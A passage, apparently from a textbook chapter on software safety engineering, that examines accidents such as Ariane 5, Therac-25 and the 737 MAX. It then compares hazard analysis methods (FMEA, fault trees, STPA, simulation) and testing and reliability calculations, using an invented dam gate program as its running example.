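The division of work does not explain all the errors Lutz found. The other groups of errors arose mainly because people misunderstood requirements, and in nearly half of these safety-related cases a requirement was missing. Better communication helps only when somebody on the project has the missing knowledge. Lutz recommended earlier searches for hazards as well as more informal talk among teams. Her sample contains only errors that testing caught. Errors that testing missed, including interactions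 that appear only in flight, may have different causes.

Later NASA figures are similar. In NASA (2013), engineers who had reviewed their own spacecraft project traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of what a function or interface had to do, not to coding errors. NASA (2023) compiled 55 serious aerospace software incidents. In 40% of them the error was absent code, a category that includes missing requirements and unanticipated situations. Only 18% fell within the software discipline itself.

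The 40% figure needs care because, after almost any accident, an investigator can name a check that would have prevented it and then describe that check as missing. The figure also covers only incidents damaging enough for people to record, so it does not measure how often missing code causes trouble in ordinary programs. Even so, hiring better programmers alone would apparently have prevented few of these incidents.

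Designers can also miss interactions between mechanical parts. Slovic and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a sudden loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. The cabin floor could collapse and damage the control cables that ran through it. An engineer who checked the floor and the cables separately could have approved both without considering how a collapsing floor would affect the cables.

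In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson studied several accidents and found that responsibility was spread among many people and that information flowed poorly between them. An engineer who notices that two parts interact dangerously then still has to find someone who is allowed to change both.

### Old assumptions in reused parts

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about forty seconds after lift-off. Two identical units measured its orientation and movement, one of them as a backup. Both ran software from the earlier Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The inquiry board that the European Space Agency set up traced the loss through these steps:

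1. A routine that aligned the units before launch kept running for about forty seconds after lift-off. Ariane 4 had needed this so that its crew could restart a countdown quickly after a late stop. Ariane 5 did not need it.
2. The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the number grew too large.
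3. Programmers had protected four of the seven conversions of this kind. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, because they expected those values to stay within range.
4. The specification required a unit to shut down after such an error. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed a fraction of a second later for the same reason.
5. As it stopped, the active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern. The main computer treated the pattern as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered so sharply that it began to break up, and its self-destruct system fired.

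The reasoning in the third step was sound for Ariane 4, because the specification did imply the requirement if the rocket followed Ariane 4's flight path. That assumption was false for Ariane 5, although the routine's code had not changed. De Florio points out that nothing in the software recorded the assumption or allowed anyone to inspect it. According to the inquiry board, the project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the units' specification. Engineers who checked the units against that specification therefore had no reason to find the problem.

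The fourth step also assumed that units break at random. Shutting down a faulty unit and relying on its twin makes sense in that case, because both are unlikely to break at once. But it offers no protection against a design fault that both units share.

There was a reasonable case for reusing the software, because it had worked on real flights and any change could have introduced new faults. But those flights had tested it only within Ariane 4's range of speeds. Similarly, suppose a gate program has worked well at one dam for ten years. That record is valuable for the next dam if the reservoir, gates and floods are alike, but much less so if the next reservoir is a tenth of the size.

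Software can also have a good record partly because other parts of the system guard against its errors. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, reused software from the Therac-20, which had a reputation for being free of faults. De Florio explains that the Therac-20 had hardware interlocks that shut it down when certain errors occurred. The errors did occur, but nobody reported them to the Therac-25's designers, who credited the Therac-20's good record to the software alone. To save money, they removed the interlocks and left the job to the software. The Therac-25 then gave several patients massive overdoses, killing or seriously injuring them.

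### A change to something another team relied on

Ariane 5 ran an unchanged program in a new environment, whereas the Boeing 737 MAX ran a changed program while the assumptions around it stayed the same.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sat further forward. When the aircraft was already flying nose-high, the engines tended to push the nose up further. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. In its first form, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when sensors measured both a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a high force on the aircraft. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

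Test flights then showed that the aircraft needed similar help at low speed. The force on the aircraft is not unusually high at low speed, so Boeing dropped the requirement for high force. The tail also has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit on its movement to 2.5 degrees. Each change had a sensible reason, but together they meant that a false reading from one angle sensor could trigger a movement four times as large as before. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. It could also act again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

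On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with an angle sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false angle reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and counter it within seconds. Boeing had tested this by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor fault that would cause the movement. A faulty angle sensor also shakes the pilot's control column as a stall warning and sets off speed and altitude alerts. The simulator pilots therefore had only one problem to deal with, unlike the crews in the two accidents, who faced several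 at once and had to work out which mattered.

In Jackson and Zave's form, the requirement was that the aircraft must stay controllable after a sensor fault. The first version of MCAS could meet it with only modest assumptions, because a bad angle reading in ordinary flight could not trigger the program. With the second version, safety depended on the pilots responding quickly and correctly. Anyone still thinking of the first version would have seen little reason to examine that response closely. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that separate groups had each received only fragments of information about MCAS, which made it hard for any of them to recognise the system's full effect.

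Prokop (2023), NASA's technical fellow for software, lists the 737 MAX among historical software failures. The aircraft's MCAS software did not fail in the narrow sense of malfunctioning. It pushed the nose down when its sensor reported a steep angle, as its specification required. Checking the code against that specification would not have revealed the danger.

### How much anyone could have foreseen

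These explanations all come from people who knew the outcome, and that knowledge distorts judgement. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the fault-tree researchers, demonstrated this in 1975. He gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending, and asked everyone how likely each possible ending had been. People tended to find an ending more likely if he had told them it was the true one. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

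*The Inconvenient Public*, an essay on product liability, observes that after an accident, what the user should have done also seems obvious to the product's makers. They remember their own care and see nothing unclear in the instructions. A designer whose aircraft has just crashed may sincerely think the right pilot response was simple, because the designer knows which alert mattered.

An article about space missions in Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, noted that root causes such as wrong units or upside-down switches "seem obvious in retrospect". The official reports listed many contributing causes for each. The Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 because of a mix-up of units, had a written interface specification and a defined testing process. People who read only the root cause may conclude that their own project is safe because it has both.

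Counting the possible interactions gives a fairer idea of how hard the dangerous one was to find. At the invented dam, checking the speed limit against the wait takes one addition. But if the program contains forty design choices, they form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and designers don't know in advance which one is dangerous. After the flood, an investigator has to look at only one pair. Checking Ariane 5's number against 32,767 would also have been easy for someone who knew which number to check.

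The accidents can still be foreseeable. All the facts needed to predict the Ariane 5 loss were in documents the project held before the launch. The same is true of the invented dam. A useful standard is whether a method that was practical at the time would have led people to the right combination of facts without a hint. The systematic search methods that engineers have developed are attempts to provide such a method.

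Some people object that this focuses on the wrong problem, because usually someone had seen the danger and warned of it, and the organisation had not acted. The evidence for this is strong in several cases, including the 737 MAX. A congressional inquiry found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether the aircraft would be vulnerable if a single angle sensor failed. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the problem was not fixed, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

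The space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, is an older example. National Academies reviewers repeat the official commission's findings about NASA's safety organisation: its rules for reporting problems were inadequate, information did not reach the right managers, and analysts did too little to look for trends. Searching for more problems would have helped only a little, because NASA was not making good use of the information it already had.

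Brady (2016) supports the argument with customer complaints, treating each as a near miss that deserved attention. Toyota introduced a new acceleration system in 2001. Acceleration problems accounted for under 10% of complaints about the Camry in 2000 and almost 50% in 2009, the year of a widely reported fatal crash. Some of the 2009 complaints may have come from drivers who had heard about the crash, so that year's figure may overstate how clear the warning was beforehand. Figures for the years between would be better evidence.

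Hindsight also affects how people judge warnings. After an accident, investigators search the project's files and find the warning email that turned out to be right. They do not usually search the files of projects that went well, where engineers may have sent just as many worried emails about dangers that never appeared. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much attention the email deserved when it arrived.

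The objection is strongest where the warning described the whole combination. The 1992 analysis at Braskereidfoss did so, at least for the later part of the accident, so the owner needed to finish the work rather than use a new method to find that danger.

More often, each warning covered only part of the problem. At Taum Sauk, nobody connected the low readings and the height of the probes with the lowest point of the wall. The Boeing engineer asked about the sensor, while the test pilot's ten seconds showed how slowly a pilot might respond. Each warning was easier to set aside on its own, because a sensor fault mattered less if pilots responded quickly, and a slow response mattered less if the fault was very rare.

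Someone who has to approve a gate program can ask for the warnings along with the design. For each warning, the file should show who received it, what they decided, and which assumption they relied on in judging it safe to continue. If two teams have each dismissed a warning by relying on the other's part, the reviewer can at least compare their reasons side by side.

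## Searching the design for dangerous interactions

A search method gives engineers a fixed set of questions, so what they find depends less on what they happen to think of. The two methods safety analysts use most, failure-mode tables and fault trees, both begin with parts that break.

### Failure-mode tables and fault trees

In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the parts of a system and write down how each might fail, why, and what would follow. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, explain that the engineers then rate each failure for severity, likelihood and chance of detection, and turn the ratings into a priority number. They usually multiply three scores between 1 and 10, where a high detection score means that staff would probably not notice the failure. Three rows for the invented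 dam might look like this:

| Part | How it fails | Effect | Severity × likelihood × detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | Reads too low | Gates open late or not at all | 9 × 3 × 7 = 189 |
| Gate motor | Does not start | One gate stays shut, and the other two can pass only 400 cubic metres a second | 7 × 3 × 2 = 42 |
| Control computer | Stops running | Gates stay where they are | 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 |

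The motor row already shows that the dam has no spare gate. The flood in the teams' calculations brings 450 cubic metres a second, and the dam needs all three gates to pass it.

The speed limit and the ten-minute wait do not appear in the table, because neither is a failure. An engineer could add a row for "the program responds ten minutes late", but would work out its effect assuming everything else was normal, get a rise of 0.12 metres, and give it a low score. In *Automated Control Flaw Generation Procedure*, a study of a dam in British Columbia, Pavlovic and Simonovic (2016) object that this kind of table leaves out harm that occurs only when several failures happen at once.

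Fault trees do cover combinations. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed them in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, here "water passes over the dam", and works down through its causes to basic events, such as a broken motor. An "or" joins causes that are each enough alone, and an "and" joins causes that must occur together. The analyst then looks for the smallest sets of basic events that would cause the top one. At the invented dam, one such set is a single broken gate motor, and another is the loss of mains power together with a generator that does not start.

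If the mains fails in one flood out of 50 and the generator fails to start one time in 20, both fail in one flood out of 1,000, but only if the failures are independent. At Braskereidfoss, the same water disabled both the gate motors and the emergency generator.

An analyst can draw a fault tree branch for "the speed limit and the wait are both in force". But the method leads from one failure to another, so someone who asks why the gates opened too slowly will normally look for a worn motor or a low voltage. Thomas's *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* lists flawed requirements among the causes that fault trees overlook. An analyst also has to know the top event before starting, and the tree doesn't help to choose it.

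### Whether some systems are bound to have accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that for some systems no search will be enough. He had studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a relief valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut and cut back the cooling water that the reactor needed.

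Perrow sorted systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. He called interactions complex when they follow sequences that nobody planned or expected and that operators cannot see or quickly understand, and linear when the sequences are ordinary and visible. In a system with complex interactions, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, the damage spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow called the result a normal accident because it follows from how the system is built, however rarely it happens.

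He did not think extra safety devices would solve the problem, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest. He also doubted that better management would solve it. Tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, while complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to investigate, and he thought no organisation could fully provide both.

Perrow's chart classifies nuclear plants as systems with complex interactions and tight coupling. It classifies dams as tightly coupled but with linear interactions, so his theory does not predict normal accidents for them. That was reasonable for dams that a person operated by looking at the water and turning a wheel.

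Remote computer control probably makes a dam more complex in Perrow's sense, because his signs of complexity include indirect information and controls that affect one another. At Taum Sauk, one loose pipe gave false readings to both the operators' display and the automatic pump stops. *A Systems Reliability Approach to Modeling Operational Risks in Complex Engineered Systems*, a University of Maryland thesis, says that in recent decades sensors, controls, human action and poor maintenance have caused dam failures more often than extreme floods and earthquakes have.

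The effect of remote control on coupling is less clear. An operator who can move a gate from a desk saves the time it takes to drive to the dam. But a control centre also links dams that used to be separate, as at Braskereidfoss, where alarms from other stations crowded out the ones that mattered. Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgement, without a scale, so nobody can measure how far a particular dam has moved on it.

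Taum Sauk also shows that complex interactions do not always come with tight coupling. The parts interacted in ways that nobody understood, but the dam broke more than eleven weeks after workers first saw water pouring over the wall.

#### The reply from high-reliability organisations

From the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents. They spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a nuclear power plant. On the carriers they found that when the pace rose, authority moved to whoever knew most, and that even junior sailors could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly and watched one another's work. These organisations seemed to combine central control with local freedom, which Perrow had thought impossible.

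The political scientist Scott Sagan then tested both views against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The safety record looked excellent from outside, but in the archives he found a series of close calls, some of them involving the safety systems themselves. An organisation can therefore have a good record even though it has come close to disaster. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the close calls better.

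Leveson and colleagues objected in 2009 that both sides confuse safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification says. The two teams' program at the invented dam does this perfectly and still lets water over the top. A pump at Taum Sauk that stopped too often would be unreliable but safe. More backups and more careful crews improve reliability, but they do little about a wrong specification.

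She also thought Perrow gave up too early. Besides adding backups, engineers can remove interactions or give people more time. Air traffic control, one of the Berkeley group's successes, keeps aircraft far apart, which loosens the coupling between them. That makes it weak evidence that good organisation can overcome tight coupling.

Accident counts are unlikely to settle the dispute, because the accidents are rare and people can argue afterwards about whether a system was complex. Leveson's objection is the most useful to someone judging a gate program because it leads to a different kind of search, though Perrow's warning still applies to whatever that search misses.

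### Working through STPA on the invented dam

Leveson's method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from commands. The analyst works out when each command would be dangerous, then looks for reasons a controller might give it at those times. The reason can be a broken part or a program that works exactly as specified.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent. At the invented dam, these are people drowning in the river and the dam breaking. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to those losses: water passing over the dam, and the river rising faster than people can get out.

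Then the analyst draws the control loop as boxes and arrows. No arrow runs from the riverbed to the program, so the program could raise the river with no information about whether anyone was standing in it.

For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe. The command may be missing when it is needed, given when it should not be, given at the wrong time, or applied for too short or too long a time. The three dam accidents fit this scheme. The command to open never came at Braskereidfoss, a gate moved when it should have stayed still at Cleveland Dam, and the command to stop the pumps came too late at Taum Sauk.

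Here are the four ways for the command "open gate" at the invented dam:

| How the command is unsafe | Scenario | Design rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The sensor sticks at its ordinary reading while 450 cubic metres a second flow in. The gates stay still, and water reaches the top in about two hours. | Fit a second sensor of a different type, and alert the operator when the two disagree. |
| Given wrongly | The designers have added a rule that lifts the speed limit once the level has risen a metre. A technician unplugs the sensor, the program reads a full reservoir, and the gates open fully onto the anglers. | Reject any rise that no flood could cause. A metre in one minute would take over 33,000 cubic metres a second. |
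| Mistimed | The flood arrives, but the gates begin to open ten minutes later. | Begin opening within five minutes. |
| Wrong duration | A timer that protects the motors ends the movement after two hours, when the outflow is only 250. Even without the wait, the water reaches the top 70 minutes later. | Keep opening until the level stops rising, and sound an alarm if a motor has to rest. |

The speed limit alone leaves six centimetres to spare. Until the gates move, the reservoir gains 400 cubic metres of water a second and rises 1.2 centimetres a minute. It therefore uses up the six centimetres in the five minutes shown in the third row, but the sensor team's wait is ten minutes. An analyst who calculates the longest safe delay can find the interaction that both teams missed, without having to guess which pair of choices to compare.

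The analyst then checks each part of the control loop for anything that could make the gates start late. The program's wait is one cause. A partly blocked pipe might make the sensor lag, a radio link might be slow, or an operator might have left the gates on manual control. Together, these delays must not exceed five minutes, so one person needs to be responsible for that limit and divide it among the teams.

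New rules can create new dangers, so the analyst has to ask the same four questions about them. For example, a landslide into the reservoir could raise the water by a metre almost at once. The program would reject the reading as impossible and would not give the command to open when it was needed.

The example makes STPA look better than it is, because whoever writes a worked example knows in advance which delay matters. An analyst who wrote "gate opens too late" without calculating anything would have had a complete-looking table and missed the problem. In Pavlovic and Simonovic's table for a simple dam, a missing command to open is dangerous when the gate is closed, the water is above the spillway crest and the inflow is high, but harmless when the inflow is low. For a "normal" inflow, they mark the answer as depending on the numerical values that the terms stand for.

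Thomas put this step in a form that a computer can process. He describes a dangerous command by four things: the controller, whether it gives the command, the command, and the context. The context is a set of values, such as "gate closed, level above the crest, inflow high". A program can list every context, though somebody still has to decide which variables to include.

### Comparing the methods by experiment

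The *STPA Primer*, a teaching text on the method, claims that STPA identifies a "superset" of the causes that other techniques find. If so, an analyst who used STPA would not need the other techniques.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner tested the three methods on 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They split the students into three groups of seven, trained each group for two hours in each method, and then gave the group up to two hours to apply it. Every group used every method once, each time on a different system. The systems were the controllers for a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an airliner's collision warnings. Each group finished by writing one shared list of safety requirements for the software.

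| Method | Average share of the requirements found | Average share of the types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| Failure-mode analysis | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about 36% more findings than failure-mode analysis, but the groups also spent about 23% more time on it, so its advantage per hour was small. The differences in findings and time were both statistically significant.

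The shares in the first column are hard to interpret because they add up to 100%. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided each method's count by the total from all three. If they counted a requirement twice when two methods found it, the column shows only which groups wrote the longest lists. If they counted it once, no two methods found the same requirement, and the STPA groups missed more than half of all the requirements found. Neither reading supports the Primer's claim. The 70% in the second column also suggests that the other methods found some types of requirement that the STPA groups missed.

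The experiment's 21 students produced only nine lists, three for each method, and most of them had little experience of safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also took some of their classification of types from a book by Leveson, and this may have favoured the method she invented. A longer list is not necessarily more useful, since one requirement about a five-minute delay could matter more than ten about warning lights.

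They also describe an earlier case study in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes. The team found hazards that the aviation industry's standard process had left out, especially ones involving software and people. Because the study covered only one system and the team included the method's inventor, nobody can tell how much of the result came from the method and how much from the analysts' skill.

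The evidence reasonably supports adding STPA to the older methods, but the case for dropping them is weak. One of those methods, the failure-mode table, immediately showed that the invented dam had no spare gate.

### Simulating the dam

Simulation can replace some of the judgement about which combinations matter. Pavlovic and Simonovic combined it with STPA in a study of Cheakamus Dam in British Columbia. They described the dam with fourteen variables, including inflow, water level, gate position, sensor state, three power sources, debris in the spillway and landslides. Each variable could take between two and thirteen values, which gave 19,408,896 combinations. They simulated the water level over several hours from each one.

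The model included a simulated operator, which chose gate positions using rules such as "if the water level is 371 metres and the inflow is 1,000 cubic metres a second, set the gate to position 2". When readings fell between rules, it blended the neighbouring ones. Pavlovic and Simonovic based the rules on the spillway's capacity and the owner's guidelines, although they say that interviews with experienced operators would be the best source.

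Water passed over the dam in 6,524,282 combinations, about a third of the total. The simulation counted every combination once, however unlikely, so that share does not estimate the dam's chance of disaster. A quarter of the combinations began with a landslide of 30 million cubic metres, the largest on record in the area, which had come down below the site of the present dam. Three of the thirteen inflows were also higher than the newest estimate of the largest possible flood.

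The model's simplifications matter more to someone approving a gate program. It left out two of the dam's outlets and did not yet cover flooding downstream, so it could not show a gate releasing water onto people there. Pavlovic's 2016 thesis, *Automated Control Flaw Generation Procedure*, later added one of the outlets and worked through six cases of gates stuck or out of use.

The simulation ran in one-hour steps, and the gates reached their new position within a step. It therefore could not represent a ten-minute wait or a limit on gate speed, so it would have missed the interaction at the invented dam.

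Pavlovic and Simonovic kept broken parts broken and working parts working during each run. They argue that this leaves nothing out, because a part that fails halfway through puts the dam into a condition already on the list of starting points. That would be true if the fourteen variables described the dam's whole state and their values were close enough together. But the model also counts the hours until staff arrive to work the gates, and this count restarts from zero in every run.

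More detail quickly makes it impossible to list every combination. Adding ten parts, each either working or broken, would multiply the number of combinations by 1,024, to about 20 billion.

#### A cascade on Vancouver Island

Another approach is to draw combinations at random, with likely ones coming up more often. Micovic, Hartford and colleagues (2015), in *A non-traditional approach to the analysis of flood hazard for dams*, did this for three dams on the Campbell River, which stand one below another above a town of about 30,000 people. Their computer ran 100,000 floods, each built in the same way:

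1. It picked a date and an amount of rain, using the frequency of past storms.
2. It spread the rain over time and place in the pattern of one of 15 real storms.
3. It took the snow, soil moisture and starting reservoir levels from records for that time of year, except that the lowest reservoir, whose level hardly varies, always started at the same height.
4. It calculated the flow into the reservoirs and passed the water from dam to dam under the real operating rules.

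Like the rules at Alamo Dam, these rules put the safety of the dams first once the water in the top reservoir rises above a set height. Below that height, they limit the flow in the river to 700 cubic metres a second to protect the town.

Micovic and colleagues then ran everything again with the three spillway gates at each dam sometimes failing to open. They gave a single gate about a 2.5% chance of failing when needed, and all three together about a 1% chance. If the gates failed independently, all three would fail together about once in 64,000 times. They used a much higher figure because they assumed that a loss of power would stop all the gates at once.

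Gate failures made water about 100,000 times more likely to pass over the top of John Hart, the lowest dam, but made no difference at Strathcona, the highest. Strathcona has a large reservoir and another outlet that can carry almost as much water as two gates, while John Hart can store hardly any extra water. The effect of the same fault in the same kind of gate therefore depends on how tightly the gates and the water are coupled.

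The exact multiple deserves little trust. Micovic and colleagues based their gate-failure figures on discussions with engineers who maintain and test the gates. They call the figures "essentially notional" and say that even careful estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten. In 18 gate tests at five dams in the United States, gates failed to work correctly three times, and analysts there put the chance of failure at about one in ten, four times the Campbell River figure. The simulation also left out operator mistakes, false readings, debris and landslides, all of which would make overtopping more likely. The contrast between the two dams is more convincing because it follows from their storage and outlets.

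At the invented dam, engineers could run the real gate program in such a simulation, with time steps of a minute or less. The simulation would then include the combined effect of the speed limit and the wait, even if no one had suspected it. But water would pass over the top only in runs where the inflow exceeded the outflow by more than 391 cubic metres a second, so the engineers would miss the danger unless they had included floods that large.

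### Deciding when to stop searching

An analyst using STPA can check that every command in the diagram has been through all four questions, but cannot check in the same way that the diagram contains everything that matters. If the designers of the anti-theft device had drawn the car, the engine and the road, they could have filled in every box of the table without thinking of a ferry. Leveson and Thomas write that STPA covers software and operators, but they go too far in describing this as "ensuring that the hazard analysis includes all potential causal factors in losses". Pavlovic and Simonovic acknowledge a similar limit in their own method, writing that "there will always be an unforeseen external disturbance".

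The experiment with the car that would not start showed that people are also poor at noticing what a list leaves out. Analysts therefore compare their list with past accidents in similar systems, and ask people who did not work on the design to search it again. They also keep the list open to additions after the system goes into use.

Comparing the results of two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams have missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate fish populations, and software engineers have adopted it for inspecting programs. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it probably found about half of all the hazards, which suggests a total of 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

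The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the teams share a blind spot, such as never having seen a landslide, the hazards they both miss because of it do not affect the estimate.

A language model could also help search for dangerous interactions. In a study first released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, Yi Qi, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues tried using ChatGPT for STPA on a car's automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. ChatGPT was not reliable enough on its own, but some ways of combining it with a human analyst did better than experts working alone. Newer models are far more capable, so the weaknesses Qi and colleagues found may no longer apply, but the results of such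 a trial are still difficult to judge.

A model can write hundreds of entries in minutes, so it would score highly on any measure that counts entries, such as Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's. Somebody then has to read the entries, and the important one may be hard to spot. Old accidents make a poor test because the model has probably read the reports. A more informative test would give the model an unpublished design with a known dangerous interaction, and record whether it finds the interaction without a hint and how long a human reviewer takes to recognise it in the output.

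## Testing the program and calculating what the tests show

A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares its commands with the correct ones. It can reveal errors that don't appear in the design diagram used for a hazard search, such as a typing error or a wrong unit. But a test gives direct evidence only about the inputs tried, and a gate program has far too many possible inputs to try them all.

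### More cases than anyone can run

Suppose the invented dam's program has 12 inputs, such as the water level, the gate positions and the state of each motor, and each input has ten possible levels. At any one moment, there are then 10^12 (a million million) possible combinations of inputs. A computer running a million tests a second would take 11.6 days to test them all.

But the program's response also depends on its state, which depends on what happened earlier. Covering two successive moments means testing 10^12 × 10^12 = 10^24 cases, which would take the same computer about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. If the program reads its sensors once a second, its ten-minute wait alone spans 600 moments.

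Engineers in other fields also test only a few cases, but they can usually infer how the untested cases will behave. If a steel beam holds 20 tonnes, it will almost certainly hold 15. They can also build the beam much stronger than it needs to be. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this reasoning relies on smooth behaviour and on a known stress, such as weight, that brings the beam closer to breaking. Software usually has neither, and it fails on particular combinations of events, which need not be extreme.

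Suppose the designers of the invented dam have added the rule that lifts the speed limit once the accepted level has risen one metre. The gates keep opening slowly when the rise is 0.99 metres, but open fully when it reaches 1.00 metre. Tests at 0.5 and 0.9 metres would not reveal this change.

A tester who has read the program can try values just below and just above one metre, but other boundaries are harder to see. If the gate program counted the seconds since a flood began in the 16-bit format that proved too small on Ariane 5, the count would reach its limit after nine hours and six minutes, and tests with an eight-hour flood would not reveal the fault.

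### Testing combinations of inputs

Testers can cover much more ground if they stop trying to cover every complete case. In pairwise testing, they only make sure that every value of each input appears in some test together with every value of each other input. Three inputs with two values each have eight complete cases, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Mains power | Gate control | Level sensor |
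|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | automatic | working |
| 2 | on | manual | stuck |
| 3 | off | automatic | stuck |
| 4 | off | manual | working |

Test 3 would reveal a fault that needs only a stuck sensor and a power cut. But no test combines those two conditions with manual control, so a fault that needs all three would go undetected.

The savings grow quickly with the number of inputs. The gate program's 12 inputs form 66 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, so there are 6,600 combinations to cover. Each test covers 66 of them, so testers need at least 100 tests. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) mentions a tool that covers all pairs of 20 inputs, each with ten values, in 180 tests. The same tests cover all pairs among any 12 of those inputs, so 180 tests are enough for the gate program.

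Whether covering pairs is enough depends on how many conditions a typical failure needs. Kuhn (2012) gives an example that needed two: a device failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo compared results from several kinds of software:

| Software | Share of failures or faults that testing all pairs would catch | Most conditions any failure needed |
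|---|---|---|
| Recalled medical devices (109 cases) | 97% | 4 |
| Early versions of a web browser and a web server | more than 70% | 6 |
| NASA spacecraft planner, errors in its planning | more than 80% | not studied |
| The same planner, errors in its engine and interface | about half | not studied |

Kuhn and colleagues also analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data. No failure in any of these studies needed more than six conditions, so they suggest testing every combination of four to six values. For the gate program, testing every combination of four values takes at least 10,000 tests, and in practice perhaps two or three times as many. Combinations of six take at least a million tests, which a computer can run if it can also check the answers.

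NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guidance page from the US standards institute, calls this kind of testing "effectively exhaustive", but adds that nothing guarantees finding every defect. The medical data behind the claim cover only 109 of 342 recalls, because the other reports lacked enough detail to count the conditions. A failure that needs five conditions is harder to reproduce and describe than one that needs two, so complicated failures may be more common among the excluded reports.

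The tests also depend on the values the testers choose. Kuhn and colleagues count the loss of Ariane 5 as a failure triggered by a single condition, a horizontal speed higher than Ariane 4's. Even testing all groups of six inputs would have missed this failure if the highest speed tested had come from Ariane 4.

Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on the order of events, as most control programs do. If a tester gives the gate program one set of readings at a time and checks each command against the specification, the speed limit and the wait will pass every test, because both are in the specification. The tester has to connect the program to a simulated reservoir and run it through whole floods.

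The inputs to such a test include the size of the flood, the starting level and the time at which a motor breaks. Testers can cover pairs of these inputs in the same way, and will find the interaction if one of their ten flood sizes is large enough.

### How long a program must run without failing

Testers who cannot cover every case can still estimate how often the program will fail by drawing test cases at random, in the proportions expected in real use, and counting the failures. Even if the program passes every test, they still have to work out how much failure-free running would justify a particular claim about its failure rate.

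If a program fails at a constant average rate, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rate × t). Testers choose t so that a program with an unacceptable failure rate would probably fail before the test ended:

hours needed = −ln(1 − confidence) / failure rate

Civil aviation often uses a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or 10^−9 an hour. To show with 99% confidence that a program meets this limit, the formula requires 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 525,000 years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the test would take more than 50 years.

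Littlewood and Strigini show why such a strict limit is reasonable. Over 30 years in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a system that meets the limit would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

For a program that acts only occasionally, engineers measure failures per demand, where a demand is an occasion when the program must act. For a flood program, each flood is a demand. Suppose the owner wants to be 95% confident that the program fails in fewer than one flood in 1,000. The chance that a program that fails in exactly one flood in 1,000 handles n floods without failing is 0.999^n, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. The owner would therefore need to see 2,995 floods without a failure, which would take about 600 years at five floods a year.

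The 95% describes the test, not the program. A program that fails once in 1,000 floods would pass the test only 5% of the time. Working out how likely this program is to be that bad also requires knowing how likely that was before the test.

#### What happens when testers repair the program

Real tests do find failures, and programmers then repair the faults. Each repair changes the program, so the earlier hours without failure came from a slightly different program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make the program worse by any amount, and that the only way to become confident again is to run the repaired program for a long time.

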